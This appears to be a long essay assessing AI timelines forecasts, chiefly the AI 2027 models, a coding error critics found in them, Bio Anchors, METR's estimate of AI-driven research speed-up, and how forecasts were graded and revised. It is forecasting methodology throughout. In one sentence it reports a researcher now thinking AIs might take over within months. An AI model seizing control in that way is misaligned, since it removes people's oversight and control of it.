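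The AI Futures Project traced most of this to a coding error. With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fits the past much better and the exponential fits it worse. A good fit that nobody aimed for is normally stronger evidence than one produced by tuning, but the group attributes this one largely to luck, and Lifland and Jurkovic had seen METR's data when they chose the parameters. The group also thinks backcasts deserve only modest weight, because the data are sparse and noisy and combine three different sets of tasks.

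### The second method

Lifland preferred a more elaborate method, which he thought dealt better with the differences between test tasks and real work. Its first step is to estimate when AIs will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reached that level in 2026. They had to assume where scores would level off, and they chose a ceiling about a third above the best human's score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already, below the best human's score.

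The simulation did not use the fitted curve. Each forecaster entered his own range of dates, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Titotal asked what the step was for, since the forecasters then also had to guess the time horizon and how fast it was growing at that date. The AI Futures Project defended adjusting a fitted trend by judgement and noted that the supplement had listed both men's ranges. But it largely agreed that the step had no point, blamed a lack of time, and dropped it from its next model.

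After RE-Bench, the method adds the time needed to extend the time horizon and then to close six further gaps, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. These times are estimates about AIs that did not yet exist. For the feedback gap, Lifland multiplied three rough ranges with a chatbot's help, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed roughly right.

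FutureSearch's *superhuman coding in ai 2027 not so fast* endorses this method and reports the forecasting company's own results from it. The central estimates for the six gaps add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch. The resulting medians were 2027, 2028 and 2032. The forecasters agreed on the structure, so most of the five-year spread came from their different beliefs about its parts.

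Some of AI 2027's defenders already regard the curve-fitting as only a rough check that beliefs the forecasters had formed in other ways were not absurd. Kokotajlo thinks this understates the modelling's role, because the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. But a model this flexible could have made many other dates look plausible too.

### Bio Anchors

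The same dispute arose over an earlier forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report known as Bio Anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and how fast companies' supply of computation was growing, adjusted for better algorithms. She calculated the arrival date from these two estimates. Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. One was based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and another on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Her median date was in the 2050s.

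Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, replied in 2021 that the method was unsound. He saw no reason to think the biological figures showed what an AI would need, and he expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought nobody knew the date, but that Cotra's dates were more likely too late than too early. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two parameters that its author barely examined.

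The biological guesses had little effect on the result, though they drew much of the criticism. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the estimate. The pace of algorithmic progress mattered far more, but Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition and assumed that progress would be somewhat slower than the study had found. She estimated progress at about 30% a year, and a later estimate put it at about 200%.

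The growth rate mattered more than the biology in Cotra's model. Because of the low figure and some smaller errors, the model had effective computation growing 3.6-fold a year, while the later estimate was 10.7-fold. Growing by a factor of a trillion takes roughly 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. A tenfold error in the biology would have moved the date by only about one or two years. Similarly, in AI 2027's model, a huge error in the required horizon doesn't move the date much, but a small change in the pace moves it by years.

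In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader objection to published probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argued that forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a well-tested theory of causes on which to base these probabilities, so the figures are personal judgements that governments should not use to make policy. Timelines models have a somewhat better basis, because METR's trend comes from measurements. But nobody has yet observed AIs with a horizon of a month or ten years, so the step from the trend to a superhuman coder has no track record either.

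### What a model adds to its inputs

People can learn something new from a model whose inputs are their own judgements, because they do not see everything their beliefs imply. Someone might believe that the horizon now doubles every 4.5 months, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and that superhuman coders are at least ten years away. Each belief sounds reasonable, but under the model's formula the first two lead to an infinite horizon in under four years. The person then has to give up one of the three beliefs or explain why an infinite horizon would not be enough for superhuman coding.

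Titotal found a similar conflict in the modellers' assumptions. For one of the six gaps, they assumed that the horizon would be doubling every three months, but their own superexponential curve implied a doubling time of less than half that by then. A critic could not have found this conflict in a forecast with only a date and a few paragraphs of reasons.

Building a model can also move forecasters away from the date they started with. Lifland told AXRP that his median for AGI was in the mid-2030s a year before AI 2027 came out, and that it moved to about 2031 after he worked on the simple timelines model. METR had published its trend in the meantime, so the model was not the only reason.

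FutureSearch prefers models to what it calls "vibe-based" forecasts because forecasters can estimate the parts separately and add them up. Someone who knows about falling computing prices can estimate the cost gap without having a view on how AIs will learn to plan. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, but they may not be, since a forecaster who is too optimistic about one gap is probably too optimistic about the others. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this by correlating the sizes of the gaps in their simulation. In Bio Anchors, the smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one.

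The AI Futures Project argues that because people have to plan around some guess about AGI anyway, intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. This is convincing as long as people treat the model's date as one piece of evidence, but less so if they give it extra weight because a simulation produced it. The simulation mostly works out the consequences of intuitions the forecaster already had.

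A model also shows which inputs deserve more research, but only if someone varies them. Cotra gave readers a tool for changing her assumptions, but she treated algorithmic progress and the price of computing as fixed values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, thought this made the model overconfident, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI 2027's original model had the same weakness, because it fixed the 10% reduction while using a 15,000-fold range for an input that mattered less on the superexponential curve.

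Finally, a model can show which observations would settle a disagreement. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and no help from AI in the research, the horizon after one year would be about 95 minutes on the exponential curve and 115 minutes on the superexponential one. Those are too close to tell apart with noisy data. After two years, the horizons would be about 10 hours and 38 hours. That difference is large, but METR's current tasks stop being reliable at 16 hours, so measuring a 38-hour horizon would take a harder set.

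## Have model-backed AI forecasts done better than unaided judgement?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until it arrives, but many shorter-term predictions from 2025 can now be checked. AI 2027 has been more accurate than most forecasts from that year, although AI has advanced somewhat more slowly than in its scenario. The related forecasting models have a more mixed record. The April 2025 model matched the growth of METR's time horizon well, but the August 2026 version gave a very low probability to the speed-up in AI research that METR reported three months later.

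### How the authors graded the story

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events up to early 2026. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If a figure rises by a given amount in four months in the scenario but takes eight months in reality, its multiplier is 0.5. In February they estimated that overall progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this to about 75% in July, when they had more data, and to between 70% and 90% in August.

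The February result depended on how they combined the multipliers. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over single predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse guide. The results differ because the second method gives more weight to categories with more predictions. Suppose ten predictions about computing power have a multiplier of 1, meaning they are exactly on pace, while one about a benchmark has 0.2 and one about revenue has 0.3. The average is 50% over the three categories but 88% over the twelve predictions.

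The choice affects the forecast as well as the grade. In the story, AIs go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those periods by the overall pace gives new dates:

| Overall pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
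| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the 65% result to a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Some individual measures were far from the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the story's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real software bugs, the story's score for mid-2025 was 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, rather than because the speed-up had grown slowly since then.

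The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, so the model was close on this measure. But most people saw a chart that the group had shared online, which contained an error and was much too steep: the time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace it showed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and judged most of the story's non-numerical predictions to be on pace. An outsider might grade the vague ones more strictly, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Lifland and Kokotajlo did publish a spreadsheet of the numerical predictions and outcomes, so anyone can weight those differently. All of these predictions concern 2025, when the story describes fairly ordinary progress, so they cannot test its account of what happens once AIs do the research.

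### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

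Measurements account for part of the change. The time horizons of new AIs had kept growing at the fast recent rate, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months, or a third of his total shift. The effect is smaller if the doublings are getting shorter.

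Kokotajlo may have been right to lower the threshold. If an AI with a short horizon already does much of an engineer's work, the old requirement was probably too high. But the lower threshold was his own impression, entered into the model as a parameter, and someone who saw only the new date could not tell whether it reflected that impression or measured progress.

By August the group was saying that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because the required horizon and the shape of the curve are so uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on company revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to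 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

Estimates of current uplift varied widely. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while an internal survey of Anthropic's staff had averaged 4. Starting at 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting at 4 to September 2027.

Kokotajlo had reason to distrust the survey. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, describes an earlier METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed they had worked 20% faster.

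Each author weighted the three methods by his own judgement. Assuming companies went as fast as was technically feasible, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But they had chosen the inputs to all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

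### METR's estimate and the November update

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed these forecasts within days. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

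Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work.

If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the same figure, which was five months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. In August, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%.

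The authors now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They defined this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AIs would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

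A speed-up of 1.7 is larger than it may sound. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, now works at METR but did not work on its report. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. Progress also depends on computing power for training, so better algorithms must be arriving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must be faster by the square of that number, or about 4 to 9 times. New ideas also become harder to find, so she suggests roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report informally. If she is right, Kokotajlo's August figure of 2, although it covered only coding, was probably much too low, and he had discounted the staff surveys too heavily.

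One outcome that a model gave a 4% chance does not refute the model, because such events happen about once in 25 tries. METR's estimate could also be too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of the increase above 1, its contribution would be only 1.24. Still, the authors looked for what was wrong with the model rather than dismissing the result as bad luck, and they reached no firm conclusion.

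A rerun of the forecast using only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's August runs had reached a speed-up of 1.7, so this result depends on unusual parameter combinations that earlier evidence had given little reason to examine. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

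Critics objected mainly to the step from faster research to superintelligence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts METR's report as evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether AIs would then surpass experts in every other field. People who expect slow progress often think that collecting data outside AI research will hold AIs back, and METR did not study this. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration, since METR had ruled out only faster growth in computing power for training. This second objection would also weaken the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, which the first does not affect.

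Other people changed their forecasts after reading the same report. Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* how the alignment researcher Paul Christiano came to think AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and how Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. He also found many sceptics. METR's estimate could evidently change people's forecasts substantially without the AI Futures Project's simulation.

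### How other forecasters did

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than actually occurred. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results, including his own from a forecasting panel that also polled experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these examples:

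| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
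| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Surveyed researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that the developments they predicted within six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done well. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

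This comparison favours anyone who tends to expect fast progress. Most of these measures depend on the general pace of AI, so a forecaster who guessed that pace correctly would look skilled on nearly all of them. Slow progress over those 18 months would have reversed much of the ranking. Company leaders also had an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill, because they could see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on new ones.

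METR's faster trend line did about as well as AI 2027's model at forecasting the time horizon. The model starts at 15 minutes in early 2025, and reaching three hours takes about 3.6 doublings. That would take 12.5 months on METR's faster trend, which doubles every 3.5 months, and 25 months on its slower long-run trend. Without counting any help from AI in the research, it would take about 14 months on AI 2027's superexponential curve and 16 on its exponential one. The actual time was about 13 months, although METR revised its tasks in the meantime, so the start and end points are not exactly comparable.

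The main difficulty was deciding which trend to extend. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time between METR's two trends, and Todd writes that his forecasts were often halfway between them. All three would have done better with the faster trend. But nobody can tell from a trend line how long the trend will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster trend, argues that at least one of three things must be true: AIs will master the benchmarks without becoming AGI, the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will come in the late 2020s.

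Todd's informal judgement also compares well with the August model. By May 2026 he had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be driving the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. Nobody can score that remark because he gave no probability, whereas the AI Futures Project's miss is visible because its published model gave one.

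The RAND review explains why a good record on such questions may not carry over to AGI. Forecasters can be accurate about next year's test scores and poor at predicting a vaguely defined event years away. An analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failures. Sarma and colleagues describe different weaknesses in each method:

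- Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Asking about the full automation of labour, instead of machines that can do most jobs, moved researchers' median by more than 69 years.
- Prediction markets have good records on clear short-term questions, but they need a precise definition of AGI, which probably makes the target easier and the date earlier.
- Models based on computing power state their assumptions openly, but small changes in those assumptions can move the date by decades, and nobody has systematically replicated the main ones.
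- Trend extrapolation uses observable data, but it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

They rate trends in computing power, investment levels and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been.

### What the model contributed

Readers can easily mistake the success of a scenario for the success of its model. AI 2027 could turn out to be close to events even if its model did not predict them. A model could also predict events correctly without improving on what its authors already believed.

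There is good evidence that the story has been closer to events than many critics expected. One sceptic's *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecast that AI would not substantially speed up software projects or outperform most coders. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic a great deal, though the forecast's deadline has not yet passed. The philosopher Dan Williams now grants, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), that believers in imminent superintelligence are right about the direction of AI. He separates this from their claims about its speed and scale, which the record so far supports less well.

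The critics and the authors also disagreed less than the title suggested. A reply to the sceptic's predictions pointed out that the authors expected timelines longer than 2027, and *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the story will have been more accurate than its authors' median forecasts.

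It is harder to tell whether modelling improved the authors' judgement. Lifland's median for AGI moved several years earlier around the time he worked on the first model, which now looks like the right direction. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication. In January 2026, after the group had built its more elaborate second model, it was the end of 2030. If AGI arrives by 2028, his earlier estimate will have been better. He had also written the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021 without a simulation, and the launch post praised its accuracy. But one successful scenario is weak evidence for unaided judgement, because people tend to forget the ones that fail.

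A better record would require forecasters to write down their own probability before seeing the model's output, then record that output, their final forecast and a simple trend line as a baseline. One way to compare these is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, the model gives it 4%, the forecaster settles on 10%, and the event happens. The initial forecast scores 0.64, the model 0.92 and the final forecast 0.81, so in this case the model made the forecast worse.

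The forecasters would need to answer dozens of questions, because one would prove little. The questions would have to cover subjects as different as revenue, test scores and the speed of research, and years of both fast and slow progress. The AI Futures Project already publishes its authors' overall forecasts separately from the model's results. It would also need to publish what each author believed before running the model.

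## Do published models get checked and corrected?

Outside critics found errors in AI 2027's timelines model, and its authors corrected them, as defenders of explicit models would hope. But the process took months and depended on a few volunteers. By then a large audience had read the story or watched the video, and few of them had any reason to look for a correction.

### The case for writing a model down

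In *Why Model?* (2008), Joshua Epstein, who simulates societies on computers, argues that people who reject models use them anyway. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic will spread is relying on assumptions, but while those are unstated, nobody can tell whether they are consistent or what follows from them. When people ask Epstein whether he can validate his model, he asks whether they can validate theirs. His is written down, so other people can rerun it, compare it with data and vary its parameters to see which uncertainties matter most.

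Epstein also gives sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, such as explaining events or working out what data to collect. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when they will strike. This part of his defence is less useful to AI 2027, because its authors gave predictive accuracy as their goal.

Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the text of AI 2027, defended invented numbers in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, a 2013 essay on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. One of his examples is a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the puzzle, 1% of the women tested have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of cancer, yet most doctors guess about 80%. A doctor who has forgotten the 1% and guesses 3% would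 get 20% by applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Even if she guessed 10%, she would get 48%, which is closer to the correct answer than most doctors' guess.

A commenter objected that exact figures can mislead. If someone says a computer has a 0.05 chance of breaking down each month, listeners may suppose the number came from a technical manual, whereas "a fairly small chance" shows that the speaker hasn't investigated. Alexander agreed that people should clearly label made-up numbers as made up, and that it is better to test how much the answer depends on them.

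The doctor in his example uses Bayes' theorem, which is certainly correct, and has to guess only one of its three inputs. An AI forecaster who guesses most of the inputs and the shape of the curve has less reason to expect that arithmetic will improve on intuition.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes". Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. A person who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming it is far away, and one who avoids expensive commitments because the future is so uncertain is assuming it may be close, but neither has written down a forecast that others could correct.

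Correction should work in four steps. A modeller writes down an assumption, and an outside reader notices that it is wrong or conflicts with another one. Someone then corrects the assumption and reruns the model to see how much the results change. Finally, the modeller publishes a revised version.

Other AI forecasts have also had their numbers challenged. An analysis by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, estimated that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computing power than running GPT-4. Kokotajlo said in the comments that this was far too high, and the two had a productive exchange. The AI Futures Project says that an earlier forecast, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, had some key parameters badly wrong, and that correcting them moves its median date from about 2040 to about 2030.

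### A coding error in the AI 2027 model

AI 2027 offered to pay people who found faults in it. It eventually paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, who had found that the forecast hardly depended on the time horizon it started from.

Titotal's backcast exposed the most important coding error. The program moves forward one day at a time, and titotal ran it backwards by making the step negative. For 2022 it gave a speed-up from AI of less than 1, which would mean that researchers worked more slowly than they would have without AI. Titotal attributed this to an unjustified equation. The AI Futures Project investigated and found that the code did not do what Lifland had intended.

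The model needs a path for the speed-up of algorithm research, which rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two numbers, the square root of their product:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to do this with the gain above 1, because he thought that going from a 5% speed-up to 10% was about as hard as going from 50% to 100%. The gains at the two ends are 0.1 and 7.5, so the halfway value should have been:

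1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Applying the two rules at other points gives these speed-ups:

| Share of the progress to a superhuman coder | As coded | As intended |
|---|---|---|
| −25% (in the past) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0% (the start) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% (superhuman coder) | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two versions agree at the start and end, so someone who compared the inputs in the code with those in the supplement would have found nothing wrong. In between, the simulated AI speeds up research too soon, which makes the forecast date earlier.

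Publishing the code was necessary but not sufficient for finding this error. The supplement did not describe the rule precisely enough for an outsider to see that the code departed from it. Titotal could see that the results made no sense, but recognising the cause took someone who knew what Lifland intended. If Lifland had been less willing to look, the dispute might have stayed on whether the equation was reasonable.

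The mistake was also one that only a modeller could make, because it was in the code. Lifland's belief about how speed-ups grow was defensible, but he didn't notice that the code didn't match it. The group says it would have caught the error if it had run the model backwards before publication, a test that titotal ran by changing the sign of one number.

### How far the forecast moved

Correcting this error alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. All the corrections and improvements that titotal and Johnson prompted, plus a few smaller ones by the authors, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

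Measured from April 2025, the corrections moved the median from 28 months away to 55, almost doubling the expected wait. The AI Futures Project says revisions of this size are normal in a young field and don't show that the model was bad. The group is right that a 30% chance would still have been worth preparing for. But readers who took the 55% as a careful estimate trusted it too much. The figure was wrong partly because of a programming mistake that most of them could not have found.

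In their first reply, the authors wrote that titotal's points were not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. They later crossed this out and added that a significant change was plausible.

Lifland's personal forecast needed less correction than the model did. At publication, the two methods gave him medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his own median was 2030, partly because he expected the models to have flaws he didn't know about. Readers who took their date from the simulation didn't allow for such flaws.

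The repair made the program match what Lifland believed about AI research, but he could still have been wrong, so the corrected date was not necessarily closer to the truth. The group's forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, as AI progress sped up.

### The December 2025 model

By December 2025 the group had replaced the model altogether. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a single simulation with three stages. AIs first take over coding, then acquire the "research taste" to choose experiments and learn from them as well as the best human researchers, and finally improve themselves without human help. The new model answers some of titotal's criticisms better than others:

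| Criticism of the old model | What the group did |
|---|---|
| It implied impossible speed-ups in the past | Modelled in more detail how AI speeds up research, and compared the results with estimates for past years |
| Nobody had compared its path with history | Started the simulation in 2012 |
| The step based on the RE-Bench tasks served no purpose | Removed it |
| Outsiders could not easily explore its behaviour | Built a website where anyone can change the parameters |
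| Guesses looked like findings | Stated that only some parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses |
| The accelerating curve had little support | Kept the curve and wrote a longer defence of it |
| It had too many parameters for so few data | Added more |

The new model's forecast for the full automation of coding is about three to five years later than the old one's. The group says most of this shift came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less of it from new evidence about AI. This supports the argument for publishing models, since criticism and further work changed the forecast more than eight months of news did. It also shows how heavily the April forecast depended on a crude part of the program.

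Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted the new model to different degrees. Kokotajlo wrote that he was mostly following the model, although its dates were later than his intuition suggested. Lifland thought it was less likely than its predecessor to contain simple bugs, because the group had tested it much more. But he set his own median at mid-2032, rather than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

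### Is a larger model harder to check?

Titotal counted nine parameters in the old time-horizon method and about 14 in the second method. The new model has 33. Testing how its parameters interact two at a time would involve 528 pairs, compared with 36 for a nine-parameter model.

Lifland revised the original model in May 2025, adding equations for research labour and for the accumulated stock of research but leaving most of them unexplained. The added complexity deterred titotal, who did not have "the time or motivation" to dig into the equations and argued that a more complicated model is often worse when data are scarce. The AI Futures Project agrees that simplicity is a virtue, but says that if it left out an important influence on AI progress, it would have to adjust the answer by intuition. Critics would then have fewer equations to check, but they could not inspect the adjustment, which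 would be larger.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined the new model and found it very complex. He wrote an eight-parameter alternative in about 15 hours, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He objected most to the parameter that sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it could move the new model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

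Kwa's model leaves out the time horizon. In it, AIs do a growing share of research tasks, and the people who do the rest limit progress. If AIs do a fraction f of the work and their part takes almost no time, research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which is twice as productive when AIs do half the tasks, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. His median date for 99% automation was in 2032, and he concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification.

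The similar dates are some evidence that the extra 25 parameters don't create the result by themselves. But Kwa took his inputs partly from other timelines models and from asking around, and his figures for computing power after 2030 roughly follow the AI Futures Project's, so the two models could agree because they share a mistaken assumption. He also doubted that anyone could test his model against the past, because AI had automated little research before 2025.

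Comparing a complicated model with a simple one is also a poor way to catch coding errors. The interpolation error moved a median by nine months, and two models with different structures and milestones could easily differ by that much even if neither had a bug. To find such an error, someone still has to read the code or test it on a case with a known answer.

By August 2026 the authors had come to share Kwa's worry about the time horizon. That month, Lifland and colleagues published a simple version of the coding-uplift method, with only three parameters and a web page for trying other values. They said its results were similar to the full model's. Readers can quickly check and dispute three parameters, but this doesn't show what the full model's other parameters do.

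### Who checks, and who hears about it?

Titotal posted the critique on 19 June 2025, 11 weeks after AI 2027 came out. Titotal had first planned to dismiss the project and wait for its predictions to fail, but the project kept spreading. The critique therefore came after the public had heard about the model, though readers might expect experts to check a model first. AI 2027 got this scrutiny because it was already popular, and a less popular scenario with the same error might never have drawn such a critique.

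The work was also poorly paid. Titotal examined about 300 lines of code in their spare time and wrote an article almost as long as the supplement it criticised. If that took even 50 hours, the bounty came to $10 an hour. The article covered only the timelines supplement, not the other four.

Other people had looked without finding the same problems, though most of those who gave feedback before publication probably read the story and not the code. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes another outsider who looked briefly at the simulation. That person distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed how strange it was, along with several other issues. Publishing code lets outsiders look for errors, but readers may easily take its being public as evidence that someone has already checked it.

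The critics needed checking too. Titotal had Lifland read the critique before publishing it, and afterwards withdrew a claim that the supplement had omitted a parameter. When the AI Futures Project tried to reproduce titotal's backward runs, it got somewhat different results and suspected a problem in titotal's version. These exchanges are good evidence for the defenders' account of how criticism works between people who read code.

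Evidence that the corrections reached anyone else is harder to find. The authors put Lifland's May update on the website in June without announcing it, and Lifland apologised for that. Their full reply to titotal's critique came about six months after it. Nobody seems to have surveyed the story's readers to find out how many heard that the model had changed.

The replacement model was unlikely to reach as many people as AI 2027. The AI Futures Project said in a blog comment that it had not aimed the model at as wide an audience, although it would like others to make more accessible forecasts. Newspapers did cover the later dates, but several compared the wrong figures and made the change look larger than it was. Some people therefore got a distorted account of the revision, probably without learning that a coding error had contributed to it.

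Many readers of the story had never seen the 55% figure and might have remembered only that the date had detailed research behind it. Correcting the figure in a supplement they never opened would not have changed that impression. In November 2025 the authors added a notice to the front page, where it was easier to find, but it did not mention the coding error or the lower chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

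## Was AI 2027 received as rigorous research?

Many journalists and bloggers called AI 2027 a report or a paper. But the best-known people who took it seriously mostly cited its authors' past forecasts or responded to the story, and hardly mentioned its quantitative models. Most public discussion of the models came from specialists, including some of the harshest critics.

### What prominent readers said

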